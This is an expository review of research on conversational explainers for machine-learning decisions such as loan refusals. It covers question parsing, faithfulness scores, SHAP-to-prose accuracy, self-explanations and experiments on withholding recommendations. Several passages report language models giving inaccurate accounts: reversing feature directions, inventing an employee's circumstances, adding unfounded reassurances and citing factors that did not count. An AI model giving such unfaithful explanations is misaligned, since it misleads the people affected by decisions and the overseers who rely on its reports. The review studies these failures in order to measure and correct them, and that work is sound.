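New combinations are commands whose structure did not appear in the training data. They matter because someone following up a suspicion may well combine conditions in a way the designers didn't foresee, such as "What if neither my postcode nor my job had counted?" The 24.1% figure seems to come from only 29 questions.

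These results are now mainly of historical interest, because general-purpose language models have largely replaced small models trained for one dataset. The change took time, and *CoXQL* (2024) reports that none of the language models it tested correctly parsed "Top 3 important features for id 3!", where 3 is both the number of features and the id.

Newer systems mostly use function calling. The developer gives a language model a list of functions with descriptions, and the model returns the name of the function to run and its input values. In *Explainability Assistant*, Krjutškov, Barbu and colleagues (2026) tested this approach with 20 functions for explaining forecasts of a building's energy use. On two sets of 100 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced exactly the right calls 94% and 93% of the time. The rates were 74% and 79% for GPT-5 mini, and 78% and 74% for Llama 3.3 70B.

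Krjutškov and colleagues present the 94% as an advance on TalkToModel's 76.8%, but TalkToModel earned that score on one dataset with different questions. Two of the four newer models also scored about 76.8%, so function calling alone doesn't explain the improvement. Language models wrote 80 of the 100 questions in each set, and the researchers checked and corrected them, so the wording may be tidier than what a worried applicant would type.

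*SimXAI* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters. The model chose the right function for 86% of 462 standalone questions, 88% of 26 questions in short conversations, and 92.5% and 96% of the questions in two sets of longer conversations. These scores cover only the choice of function, so a response would still count as correct if someone asked what would happen with a different postcode and the system changed her debt instead.

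Misreading questions seems to matter a lot in practice. Nguyen and colleagues replaced TalkToModel's language components with SimXAI and left its explanations unchanged. The share of questions about a diabetes model that 30 lay users answered correctly rose from 59.0% to 92.1%. Some of the questions required several turns, which the older components handle badly.

The Explainability Assistant also offers a simple safeguard. Before it runs anything, it describes what it will do, such as predict consumption for a given case and find the features that most influenced the prediction. By reading this description, the applicant could notice that the system was about to look up her income, even if she knew nothing about attribution methods.

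### Choosing an explanation method

TalkToModel chooses among five candidate explanation methods. One is KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that needs only the classifier's inputs and outputs. The other four are versions of LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour around one case. They differ in how quickly they discount examples further from that case.

The selection rests on the idea that disturbing the most important features should change the prediction most. For a case x, Slack and colleagues add random noise to the k features that an explanation ranks highest and average the change in the model's probability f over 10,000 draws. They call the result the fudge score:

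Fudge(k) = average of |f(x) − f(x + noise on the top k features)|

The noise comes from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05. For categories such as postcodes, the software instead substitutes a random value from the dataset 30% of the time. The faithfulness score adds up the results for the top feature, the top two, and so on:

Faith = Fudge(1) + Fudge(2) + … + Fudge(K)

K is half the number of features, rounded down.

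In an invented model with four features, the predicted probability rises by 0.8 for each unit of A, 0.6 for each unit of B and 0.1 for each unit of C, and does not depend on D. Disturbing A alone changes the probability by 0.032 on average, disturbing B alone by 0.024, and disturbing both by 0.040. An explanation that ranks A first and B second scores 0.032 + 0.040 = 0.072. One that ranks B first and C second scores 0.048, so TalkToModel does not select it.

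An explanation that ranks the right two features in the wrong order scores 0.064. TalkToModel counts this as a tie because it is within 0.01 of the best score. It then selects the method whose rankings change less when the input changes slightly, which could well be the one with the wrong order.

The score also has two larger gaps. It does not measure direction, so an explanation with the right ranking and every sign reversed would score full marks. It also covers only the top half of the ranking. The bank's model has five inputs, so K is 2, and the postcode ranks last by absolute size, after income, debt, credit history and job tenure. A method could report almost anything about the postcode without losing a point, as long as it kept the postcode out of the top two.

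Small amounts of noise may also be a poor test for models made of decision trees, whose output changes in steps. A feature can contribute a lot to the prediction even when its value is too far from any threshold for the noise to change the output. The procedure also always selects one of the five candidates, even if all of them describe the model badly.

TalkToModel can also answer some questions without attributions. When a user asks what would happen with a different postcode, it can change the postcode and run the model again. The answer is faithful to the model because it reports the model's actual output, but it holds only for that particular change.

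### Templates, tools and free answers

Templates make wrong wording unlikely because the developer writes the sentences in advance and the software only fills in the numbers. But they also limit what users can ask. Slack and colleagues found that the few messages TalkToModel couldn't handle were mostly requests such as "more description". Moore and Swartout had made much the same complaint about expert systems.

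A language model that calls tools can explain the same result in several ways. In SimXAI, the model chooses one of 11 functions and takes the details it needs from the question and the earlier conversation, prompting the user for any that are missing. It then writes a reply from the function's result. In a test with 71 questions about two applications, the replies matched the results 93.6% and 91.5% of the time.

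In longer conversations about sentiment analysis, SimXAI chose the right function 92.5% of the time and worded the result correctly 93.6% of the time. If these errors are independent, about 87% of answers are right on both counts, and someone who asks three questions gets three right answers only about 65% of the time. These figures exclude errors from explanation methods that are unfaithful to the model, which Nguyen and colleagues explicitly did not test. SimXAI can also reply from the language model's own knowledge without calling a function, which leaves no result to compare the reply with.

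The freest design has no tools. Zhang and colleagues, whose participants asked chatbots about explanations of image classifiers, used LLaVA-1.5, a model that takes both images and text, and a version of it with extra training called EMCEE. Three annotators judged the facts in 60 of the answers, ten for each chatbot and type of question:

| Type of question | LLaVA-1.5: factually correct | EMCEE: factually correct |
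|---|---|---|
| Basic concepts | 70% | 83% |
| The explanation on the screen | 77% | 87% |
| Wider questions | 70% | 80% |

The ordinary chatbot was wrong about a quarter of the time. To produce EMCEE, Zhang and colleagues had the model write 2,000 practice conversations, removed the answers that a separate detector flagged as false, trained the model on the rest, and repeated the process five times. One false answer in these synthetic conversations was that Grad-CAM, an explanation method, has no limitations. The detector was only 79.5% accurate.

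The improvement is useful but doesn't address faithfulness. The detector learned from 1,500 true and false statements about machine learning in general. It could reject the claim that SHAP works only for certain data points, but it cannot check whether a particular postcode counted for or against a particular applicant. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not filter out answers that fail to match the context. LLaVA-1.5 is also old, and newer models would probably get more of the general facts right.

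### Putting SHAP values into prose

Wording errors are easiest to count when a language model is given the correct attributions and only has to describe them. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, trained classifiers on four datasets about credit, employment, school results and law school. From each dataset they took 100 people with an unfavourable prediction. Five language models received each person's details and the three features with the largest SHAP values, and wrote a short explanation for that person.

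Van den Bulck and colleagues checked the results with a method like the one in *How good is my story?* (2024). A second language model extracts the claims from each explanation, and software compares them with the SHAP table. They checked 100 of these extractions by hand and found 94 fully correct.

| Language model | Feature values correct | Direction correct | Order of importance correct |
|---|---|---|---|
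| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |

GPT-4o mini scored 71.2% for direction, but a program that called every feature harmful would have scored about 60%, since the published figures imply that roughly two in five of the features counted in the person's favour. If GPT-4o mini's errors are independent, it got all three directions right in only about 36% of its explanations, compared with 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

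In 86% of the direction errors, the explanation presented a favourable feature as a reason for the bad outcome. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements plausible falsehoods. For example, in the employment data, one to five years of experience, perhaps surprisingly, always counted in an employee's favour. GPT-4o mini's explanations reversed this in 37 of 39 cases, with reasons such as more experience being linked to stability and commitment. The errors therefore cluster where the model's behaviour is unexpected, which is also where people would learn something new from an explanation.

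Automatic correction can remove many of these errors. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026), an automatic check flagged at least one error in 30 of 100 explanations. The software identified which feature had the wrong value, direction or rank, and a language model used this feedback to rewrite the text. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number of flagged explanations fell to 6 after one round and 3 after two.

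He and Martens had deliberately started with the worst of four batches, which left more room for improvement. Their check also counts a missing value as correct, so a rewrite could improve its score by replacing a wrong number with "many". More detailed instructions for fixing each error left 8 or 9 faulty explanations instead of 3. When they added feedback on how smoothly the text read, the order of importance became less accurate on four of the five datasets, so making the text more plausible seems to have made it less faithful.

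These checks assume that the SHAP table describes the model correctly. They detect wrong wording, but an accurate description of a misleading table would pass.

### When an omission leads to a false statement

The language models rarely left out any of the three features in the prompt, and even the worst mentioned 94.3% of them. But this completeness score measures only how much of an already shortened list an explanation covers. For the loan applicant, the three largest contributions are income (+1.0), debt (−0.9) and credit history (+0.9). An explanation that covered all three would score 100% even if it left out job tenure and postcode.

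It would also make the refusal hard to explain, because the three contributions add up to +1.0, which would mean a 73% chance of approval. A language model given only these three facts has to justify a refusal with reasons that, taken together, favour lending. The school data had a similar problem, with all three features favouring the student in 33% of cases. Two of the language models then described favourable features as risks, and told students who had never failed a class that their record showed past challenges. Leaving factors out of the prompt seems to have caused these false statements.

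With SHAP, arithmetic can reveal this kind of omission, because the base value and the contributions add up to the output. The applicant's output is −0.5 and the three named factors give +1.0, so the unnamed factors must total −1.5. An explainer could calculate this remainder for every reply and name another factor whenever the remainder is large enough to reverse the decision.

Reassurances can also leave less room for other factors in an explanation. In the law school data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often added that gender and race had played no part in the decision. When the prompt included race, the model added this statement for 38% of non-white applicants and 12% of white ones. Explanations with the statement mentioned 10.7% of the features outside the top three, while those without it mentioned 23.6%, probably because of the 250-word limit. The statement was true in the sense that the classifier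 did not use race as an input. A bank could truthfully say the same about a model that uses postcodes, even if postcodes closely track race.

### Asking a language model about its own decision

So far, the language model has explained another model's decision. Suppose the bank replaces its loan classifier with a language model. If the bank then asks that model why it refused an applicant, the answer is a self-explanation.

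Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes two common forms of self-explanation, a free-text reason and a chain of thought (the steps a model writes before its answer). Sun warns that either can be persuasive without being faithful, which can give people unjustified confidence in the answer. Researchers usually have no table of each fact's contribution to check a self-explanation against, so they have to find out by experiment which facts affected the decision.

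A counterfactual test does this by changing one fact at a time:

1. Give the language model an application and record its decision and its stated reasons.
2. Replace the postcode, leave everything else as it was, and ask again.
3. If the decision changes, check whether the stated reasons mention the postcode.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bank changes the postcode on 1,000 applications and the decision changes in 80. Language models can answer the same prompt differently, so the bank also reruns the applications unchanged, and 30 decisions change anyway. The postcode therefore explains about 50 of the 80 changes. If the postcode appears in the stated reasons for only 24 of the 80, then at least 26 of the roughly 50 explanations omitted it even though it had reversed the decision.

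The test also needs a comparison with the 920 applications where the decision stayed the same. If 30% of those explanations mention the postcode too, a mention doesn't indicate whether the postcode changed the decision. Without this comparison, a language model could pass the test by listing every fact in the file.

The opposite failure is to give a reason that had no influence on the decision. Researchers can look for it by changing the input that the reason cites and seeing whether the decision changes. An unchanged decision does not prove that the reason had no influence, because an applicant with heavy debts and no income might be refused for either reason alone.

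Van den Bulck and colleagues made similar swaps with language models that were explaining a classifier's decisions, where the true reasons are known. In the school data, the prompt included each student's health but stated that the classifier had not used it. GPT-4o mini still mentioned health in 27.9% of its explanations for students in poorer health, compared with 1.8% for healthier ones. In nearly half of these mentions, it claimed that health affected the outcome. When the researchers changed the prompt to describe the healthier students as in bad health, the share of explanations for those students that mentioned health rose from 2% to 44%, although the classifier's decisions were identical in both versions.

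This experiment doesn't test how well language models explain their own decisions, and a model might have better access to its own processing than to a classifier's. But GPT-4o mini had the right answer in its prompt and gave a more plausible one instead. A model explaining its own decision usually has no such answer to copy, which is a reason to be cautious about its explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 did not make this mistake of bringing health into their explanations.

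Counterfactual tests also have limits. Someone has to choose which facts to change. With five inputs, software can try them all, but an application letter contains many details that might matter, including its tone. Two facts may also matter only in combination, so that changing either one alone has no effect. Sun's thesis includes a framework for checking whether existing measures of chain-of-thought faithfulness are reliable, so a good score on one of them is not yet strong evidence of faithfulness.

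### Whether further questions expose a false account

Follow-up questions might expose a false account, because each new answer adds a claim that someone could check, and two answers may contradict each other.

A language model usually bases each new answer partly on its earlier ones. If those attributed a decision to debt and job tenure, "No, your postcode made no difference" is the natural continuation, whether or not it is true. Developers encourage this consistency for good reasons. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether SimXAI's replies used the earlier conversation coherently, and the replies did so in 90.9% and 94.7% of the cases that required it. But an answer that coherently extends an earlier mistake would also pass that test.

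An explainer can also add supporting detail to a false statement. In the employment data, GPT-4o mini sometimes replaced an employee's real circumstances with those most common among successful employees, then explained the false circumstances. It told people with outside job offers that they had few, and that this might suggest a lack of confidence in their current role. These errors occurred in single explanations rather than dialogue, but a follow-up question about the offers would start from the false claim.

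Asking again can make a user more likely to end up with a false answer if the user decides when to stop. Nguyen and colleagues criticise ECHO, another explainer that calls tools, because its developers suggest letting the language model try again until the answer is satisfactory. Users can judge an answer's plausibility, but often not its faithfulness. Suppose the true answer sounds odd, and each attempt has a 30% chance of producing a plausible falsehood instead. A user who keeps rejecting the odd answer has a 66% chance of getting a falsehood within three attempts (1 − 0.7³).

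In He and Martens's experiment, repeated challenges reduced the number of faulty explanations from 30 to 3. The challenges worked because each one came from a comparison with the SHAP table, not from asking the language model whether it was sure.

It therefore matters to the loan applicant whether her question triggers a new calculation. If she asks "Did my postcode matter?", the system may only produce another sentence consistent with its first. If she asks it to run her application again with a different postcode, and it actually does, she learns a fact about the model. She can't tell these replies apart by their wording, so the interface has to show which calculation, if any, each reply came from.

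## Do people decide better when the recommendation is withheld?

Three experiments have compared evaluative AI with ordinary recommendations, and their results conflict. People judging house prices did better without a recommendation. Among people estimating incomes, the evaluative AI group had the worst average score, though the differences could be due to chance. On word puzzles, accuracy was about the same either way, but people without a recommendation took much longer.

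All three experiments used the Brier score, which measures how far people's stated probabilities are from what turned out to be true. If p is the probability someone gives to an event, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, then over a set of estimates:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Lower scores are better. Someone who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Squaring the gap penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so people score better if they know when they are unsure.

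### House prices

Le and colleagues tested evaluative AI with weight of evidence, which scores each fact about a case for or against each option. They asked 302 people recruited online to judge whether the price of each of 12 houses was low, medium or high. Participants saw six facts about each house, such as its age and location, and divided 100 points among the three price levels according to how likely they thought each was. In the instructions, the researchers warned them that the decision aid could be wrong and told them which three facts mattered most. Participants earned £4, plus a £2 bonus if they got at least nine houses right.

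One group saw the model's predicted price and the evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence without the prediction and did not know which price it was about. The hypothesis-driven group saw no prediction but could look up the evidence for each of the three prices. Le and colleagues chose the houses so the model was wrong about six of them.

| Measure | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence for a hidden prediction | Evidence for all three prices |
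|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Under-reliance | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Correct answers (implied) | 54% | 52% | 61% |
| Brier score | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Minutes taken | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

The paper does not report the row for correct answers, which is calculated from the two rows above it. Le and colleagues describe over-reliance as giving the model's answer on houses where the model is wrong, but their formula counts any wrong answer on those houses. If they applied the formula as written, people with evidence for all three prices got about 7.3 of the 12 houses right, compared with 6.5 for people with a recommendation.

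The middle column suggests why. Hiding the prediction reduced over-reliance by about 20 percentage points whether or not people could see evidence for the other prices. But people who saw evidence for only one unnamed price often answered wrongly when the model was right. Showing evidence for all three prices recovered most of that loss. People who saw only one price also had the odd task of working out which price a set of bars referred to. Gajos and Mamykina got better results from explanations alone, perhaps because the facts about food they showed were easier to apply.

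Le and colleagues measure decision quality with the Brier score, where lower is better, and the differences in score are statistically significant. However, they apply it unusually. As they describe it, p is the probability a person gave to their chosen price, and o is 1 if that choice was right. A hesitant wrong answer therefore scores better than an equally hesitant right one: at 40% confidence, the wrong answer scores 0.16 and the right one 0.36. Someone who chose at random and gave each price about a third of the points would average 0.22, better than all three groups. The score measures how well people's confidence matched their answers, but the implied share of correct answers is a better guide to whether they chose well.

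Nobody judged the houses without AI, so the experiment can't show that evaluative AI is better than no help. It also gives little support to Miller's claim that people will feel more in control without a recommendation. Ratings of control, trust, difficulty and willingness to use the aid again did not differ significantly between people who saw the prediction and people who saw evidence for all three prices.

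### How people used the evidence

Le and colleagues gave the same task to another 95 people and asked them to explain each choice. They did this separately because explaining a decision makes people think harder about it, which could have changed the main results. After removing poor answers, they noted whether each of the remaining 1,031 explanations relied on the model's evidence or only on the facts about the house.

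On all but two of the houses, people who saw evidence for all three prices relied on the evidence more often than the other groups did. They also noticed when the model was uncertain. For one house, the evidence for low and medium prices was about equally strong, and several people described being torn between them. One chose medium because the house's age counted strongly against a low price. People who saw only the evidence for a predicted price couldn't compare the evidence across prices. They mostly used the facts about the house to check the prediction, and one overruled it because it didn't seem to account for how old the house was.

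The display didn't help with the house whose evidence all pointed to the wrong price. Le and colleagues call this problem deceptive evidence. People could compare the alternatives, as Miller recommends, but the evidence against the true price was strong, and nobody in the hypothesis-driven group chose it.

Withholding a recommendation can help with some model errors much more than others. When the model is unsure, the evidence is likely to be mixed and people can see that, but when it is confidently wrong, the evidence is likely to be as one-sided as a recommendation would be. Le and colleagues chose six houses that the model got wrong, three where it was unsure and three where it was confident. By their cut-offs, a model that gives the three possible prices probabilities of 97%, 2% and 1% is confident, and one that gives them 50%, 45% and 5% is unsure. The over-reliance figures combine both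 kinds of error, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from each. Most decent classifiers make more of their mistakes when they are unsure than when they are confident, so the study's even split may understate the benefit of showing evidence for every option.

### Incomes

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) tested the approach on a task closer to the loan case, with two possible outcomes and evidence based on SHAP values. In the preregistered experiment, 375 people in Germany estimated the probability that someone's income was above the national median. Each participant judged four real people from 20 characteristics, including age, education and whether they worked part-time. Participants received £3, plus up to £6 for accurate estimates. Kornowicz kept the number of estimates low and the bonus high because Miller intends evaluative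 AI for infrequent, important decisions.

The AI was a logistic regression that classified 15 of the 20 people in the pool correctly. The evidence appeared as bar charts of factors for and against a high income, with a written summary below each chart. People in the evaluative AI group had to click a button to see each side.

| Group | People | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
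| No AI | 62 | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 77 | 0.173 | 41 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 81 | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence shown at once | 64 | 0.185 | 56 |
| Evidence behind buttons (evaluative AI) | 91 | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in Brier score were not statistically significant (p = 0.154), but this doesn't show that the designs work equally well. The gap between evaluative AI and the recommendation alone is about three times its standard error, but it is the widest of ten possible gaps, so it is weaker evidence of a real difference than it would be if it were the only comparison. The scores are also noisy because they cover only four estimates per person. A single 90% estimate that someone earns more than the median adds 0.20 to a participant's average if that person earns less.

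Copying the AI's probability every time would have scored 0.178 over the pool of 20, only slightly better than the 0.200 that people scored alone (lower is better). Kornowicz suggests this small advantage as one reason why no form of help made a significant difference.

Of the 91 people in the evaluative AI group, 57 (63%) opened the evidence on both sides every time. Kornowicz describes this as superficial engagement, which seems a little harsh, since most people opened everything. But they had only four cases and a bonus that depended on each one, so a loan officer with forty files would probably open less of the evidence.

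The evidence also seems to have replaced some of people's own thinking about the case. When asked how they had made their estimates, people without AI mentioned an average of 3.1 characteristics, while those with evaluative AI mentioned 1.6. Kornowicz interprets this as cognitive offloading, or leaving part of the mental work to a tool. People who used the AI could also write about the AI, so the counts may overstate the change. Still, they don't suggest that withholding the recommendation made people examine the case more closely themselves.

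Miller expected evaluative AI to demand more mental effort, but reported workload did not differ significantly between any of the groups.

### Word puzzles

Two designs can produce the same number of mistakes but different kinds. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, looked for such differences with word puzzles. They showed 290 people in Britain sets of 16 words and asked whether each set contained a particular theme, such as a category shared by several words. Some words were red herrings. Each person did ten puzzles with feedback and then ten without. The AI's help was GPT-4 output that Benk and Miller had prepared in advance and adjusted to be right 70% of the time.

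Their analysis uses signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two situations apart from how much evidence they need before they say yes. A hit is saying that a theme is present when it is, and a false alarm is saying so when it isn't. If H is the hit rate and F the false alarm rate, then:

sensitivity: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

criterion: c = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Z(50%) is 0, Z(84%) is about 1 and Z(16%) is about −1. Someone with 84% hits and 16% false alarms therefore has a sensitivity of 2 and a criterion of 0. If they became more willing to say yes, their hits might rise to 93% and their false alarms to 31%. Their sensitivity would still be 2, but their criterion would drop to −0.5. The lower the criterion, the weaker the evidence a person needs to say yes.

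Neither Brier scores nor sensitivity differed significantly between the five groups. People who explored evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who got only a recommendation. A difference of that size would add about 13 minutes over forty loan files.

The criterion did change. The last two columns below, which are not from the paper, show what each criterion would mean for a hypothetical person with a sensitivity of 1.

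| Help from the AI | Criterion | Themes found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.16 | 25% | 5% |
| Recommendation | 0.97 | 32% | 7% |
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.82 | 37% | 9% |
| Recommendation and exploration of alternatives | 0.95 | 33% | 7% |
| Exploration without a recommendation | 1.07 | 28% | 6% |

All three designs with a recommendation significantly lowered the criterion compared with no AI. Exploration without a recommendation did not lower it significantly, but its estimated criterion is about halfway between those for no AI and the plain recommendation, and the difference from either is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. These results support a weaker conclusion than Benk and Miller's, which is that exploration without a recommendation leaves people's standards of evidence intact.

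People who could explore alternatives as well as see a recommendation had about as low a criterion as people who saw only the recommendation, so the extra evidence did not cancel out the recommendation's effect. *From Text to Trust* (2025) reports a similar result for predictions of income and reoffending. People who saw a recommendation also read a language model's analysis of the case, either all at once or in steps, and neither version significantly changed their accuracy or how much they relied on the AI. If a bank wants evidence to guide its officers' judgement, adding it below a recommendation may achieve very little.

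Benk and Miller also claim that experts are as susceptible as novices to this shift, because task knowledge predicted people's sensitivity but not their criterion. This result shows only that more knowledgeable people did not have a higher or lower criterion overall. To test whether recommendations affected them just as much, the analysis would have to compare the size of the shift in people with more and less knowledge. The participants were also members of the public, so even the more knowledgeable ones were not professionals.

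### A bias or a correction?

Benk and Miller call the lower criterion a hidden bias, but the recommendations may have corrected a bias instead of creating one. People working without AI had an extremely high criterion of 1.16 (estimated from a statistical model, so the group's raw average may differ), and they may have been too strict to begin with. Participants had to pick out the words that supported a theme, which may have made them reluctant to say there was one.

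The answer depends partly on how often a theme was present, which Benk and Miller do not report. If half of 100 puzzles contained one, then at the rates in the table, people without AI would make about 40 mistakes and people with a recommendation and explanation about 36. If only ten contained one, the figures would be about 12 and 15, because the extra false alarms would outnumber the extra hits. Of these two groups, the one with the recommendation and explanation, which has the lower criterion, makes fewer mistakes whenever more than about 27% of the puzzles contain a theme.

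Whether withholding the recommendation helps also depends on which mistakes are worse. Benk and Miller's motivating example is a forensic analyst who matches suspects to evidence. A false match could lead to an innocent person being accused, so a high criterion makes sense. A doctor who needed that much evidence before ordering a biopsy would miss most melanomas, so a recommendation that lowered her criterion could save lives.

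Benk and Miller are right that measuring accuracy alone would have hidden the change. A bank might find that its officers make as many mistakes as before, without noticing that they now refuse more people who would have repaid and lend to fewer who would default. But keeping people's original standard of evidence is desirable only if that standard was appropriate, and the experiment does not establish that it was.

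People given a recommendation, with or without an explanation, also lowered their criterion between the practice puzzles and the later ones. The recommendations probably contributed, because people without AI got the same feedback and did not significantly change their criterion. Learning from feedback could still explain part of the change if people found out they had been missing themes.

### Why the results differ

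The experiments differed in the number of options. The houses had three possible prices, so someone who saw only the evidence for a medium price knew little about whether low or high was more likely. Evidence for all three prices provided that information. Incomes, like loans, had only two outcomes, so withholding the recommendation gave people no extra hypothesis to consider and left them to combine 20 factors in their heads. The AI had already combined these factors, and people who saw the result scored 0.173. The word puzzles also needed only a yes or no, though people could explore other interpretations of the words.

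The experiments also differed in how easily people could see the evidence. In the housing task, the evidence for a low price was already on the screen, and people used a menu to see the evidence for the other two prices. In the income task, the evaluative AI group saw no evidence until they clicked. People who saw the income evidence at once scored 0.185, compared with 0.230 when it was behind buttons, and neither group got a recommendation. If that gap is real, the buttons hurt decisions more than the missing recommendation did. But the experiment did not establish a significant difference, and it is hard to see why one or two clicks would make people decide worse than those with no AI.

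People may also open the evidence because they already have doubts. In a fact-checking experiment reported by Sun, people always saw the AI's verdict. They agreed with it 50% of the time when they said they had used the evidence and 64% of the time when they said they hadn't. The evidence may have made them more critical, or they may have consulted it because the verdict looked wrong. Lower agreement is an improvement only if people are mainly rejecting wrong verdicts.

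In both the housing and income experiments, people tended to rely on the evidence and say less about the facts of the case. Le and colleagues present this as good use of the model, while Kornowicz presents it as a possible cause of over-reliance. Either could be right. Relying on the evidence is sensible if it is better than people's own judgement, but doing so misled everyone on the house with deceptive evidence.

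A recommendation can also help by disagreeing with the person making the decision. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes an experiment in which medical experts made decisions about simulated emergencies. Giving them both a summary of the patient's information and a recommendation improved their decisions compared with no AI, but the summary alone did not significantly change their diagnostic accuracy. One suggested explanation is that a conflicting recommendation makes doctors reconsider, whereas a summary lets them look for information that supports their first idea. This would count against Miller's view, which is that recommendations cause that kind of fixation. However, the experiment tested only one kind of summary, under time pressure, and Miller's proposal would also show doctors the evidence against their idea.

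Older experiments that Kornowicz reviews had equally mixed results. Lai and Tan found that highlighted words helped people slightly and that adding a recommendation helped more. In a later experiment, Lai and colleagues found a benefit from explanations but no further benefit from recommendations. Carton and colleagues used an AI that was worse than people at the task, and neither explanations nor recommendations helped. The quality of the model may therefore matter more than how a designer presents its output.

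### How accurate the model has to be

Withholding a recommendation helps when the model is wrong and hurts when it is right, so the overall effect depends on how often the model is wrong. It was wrong on half the houses, which is unusually favourable to withholding. The following calculation, which Le and colleagues did not make, uses their averages to estimate the effect with a more accurate model.

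Compared with a recommendation, evidence for all three prices reduced over-reliance from 73.9% to 53.3%, a difference of 20.6 percentage points. It increased under-reliance from 17.8% to 24.4%, a difference of 6.6 points. Let a be the share of cases the model gets right, and s the share of avoided agreements with a wrong model that become right answers. The change in overall accuracy, in percentage points, is:

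change = (1 − a) × 20.6 × s − a × 6.6

The s is there because someone who avoids the model's wrong price could still choose the other wrong one. If every avoided agreement becomes a right answer, s is 1, which matches Le and colleagues' formula for over-reliance. If their description is correct instead, s is probably lower. The gain and loss cancel out when:

a = (20.6 × s) / (20.6 × s + 6.6)

This gives a break-even point of 76% when s is 1, and 61% when s is one half.

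| Model accuracy | Change if every avoided agreement becomes right | Change if half do |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +7.0 points | +1.8 points |
| 60% | +4.3 points | +0.1 points |
| 70% | +1.5 points | −1.5 points |
| 80% | −1.2 points | −3.2 points |
| 90% | −3.9 points | −4.9 points |

This may explain much of the conflict. With only two options, anyone who rejects a wrong answer is automatically right, so s is 1. The formula predicts a gain of 0.2 points for the income model, which was right 75% of the time, and 1.5 points for the word-puzzle AI, which was right 70% of the time. Neither experiment could reliably detect effects that small. The meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues is also consistent with the formula. Its AI was right 75% of the time, and cognitive forcing barely changed overall accuracy.

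The break-even point is only a rough guide. Participants varied enough that the increase in under-reliance could plausibly be anywhere between about 1 and 12 points, which alone puts the break-even point anywhere from about 63% to 94% when s is 1. The calculation also assumes that people would treat an accurate model the same way as one that is wrong half the time. They would probably learn to trust a better model more, whether they saw its recommendations or only its evidence, and it is hard to predict which group would change more.

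It also counts every mistake equally. If agreeing with a wrong recommendation does three times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the gain of 20.6 points counts three times as much and the break-even point rises from 76% to about 90%. A hospital might therefore withhold even a fairly accurate model's recommendations if its errors were particularly dangerous.

The same reasoning can apply to individual cases, because a model that is right 85% of the time overall is much less reliable on some of them. The bank's model gave the loan applicant a 38% probability of approval. If its probabilities are well calibrated as predictions of who will repay, refusing applicants like her is right about 62% of the time. That is well below the 76% break-even point, so withholding the recommendation might help in cases like hers. For an applicant with a 3% probability, withholding it would probably just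 take up the officer's time and cause a few extra mistakes.

Kornowicz describes a similar experiment by Ma and colleagues. Their system showed a recommendation only when the AI was more likely to be correct on that case, but it gave explanations every time. People thought more independently and relied less on the AI when it was wrong. A loan officer using such a system could also infer from a missing recommendation that the bank had less reason to trust the model on that file.

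## Do written arguments for and against a claim help people catch AI errors?

In the house-price and income experiments, people saw evidence as bars whose lengths were calculated. When a language model writes the evidence as prose, the argument can be persuasive even if the evidence is weak. A user can usually get one fluent paragraph arguing that a claim is true and another arguing that it is false. Showing people both paragraphs might protect them from a persuasive mistake, or it might make them think a settled question is still open.

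### Two early experiments

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tried explaining an AI's two most likely answers instead of one. In their product-review experiment, which Guo and colleagues later reanalysed, the explanations were highlighted words. They also tested written arguments on 20 questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. The AI was right on 65% of these questions, about as often as people working alone. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence. Some also saw an argument for that answer, and others saw arguments for its two most likely answers. One of the researchers wrote the arguments, because they found no automatic method that could do it well.

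About 100 people used each version of the AI's help. Those who saw arguments for two answers were not significantly more or less accurate than those who saw an argument for one, and neither group was significantly more accurate than people who saw only the AI's confidence. A single argument tended to help when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. Still, 66% of those who saw two arguments found the AI's help useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only its confidence.

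Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining the second answer only when the AI's confidence was below its median. For the product reviews, people agreed with the AI less often in this low-confidence half, which contained seven of its eight mistakes, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. The AI was right on 18 of the 25 reviews in that half, so a reader who doubted all of its answers there would mostly have doubted correct ones.

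Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had a language model write arguments for and against claims. They gave 80 people 20 claims each, half of them true, from a collection written to fool readers. An early version of ChatGPT wrote the explanations from ten Wikipedia passages, and its verdicts were correct for 78% of the claims. Sixteen people received each version of the help.

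| What people saw | Correct when the AI's verdict was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| The AI's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for both sides, no verdict | 73% | 56% |
| The ten passages | 79% | 54% |
| The passages, verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% |

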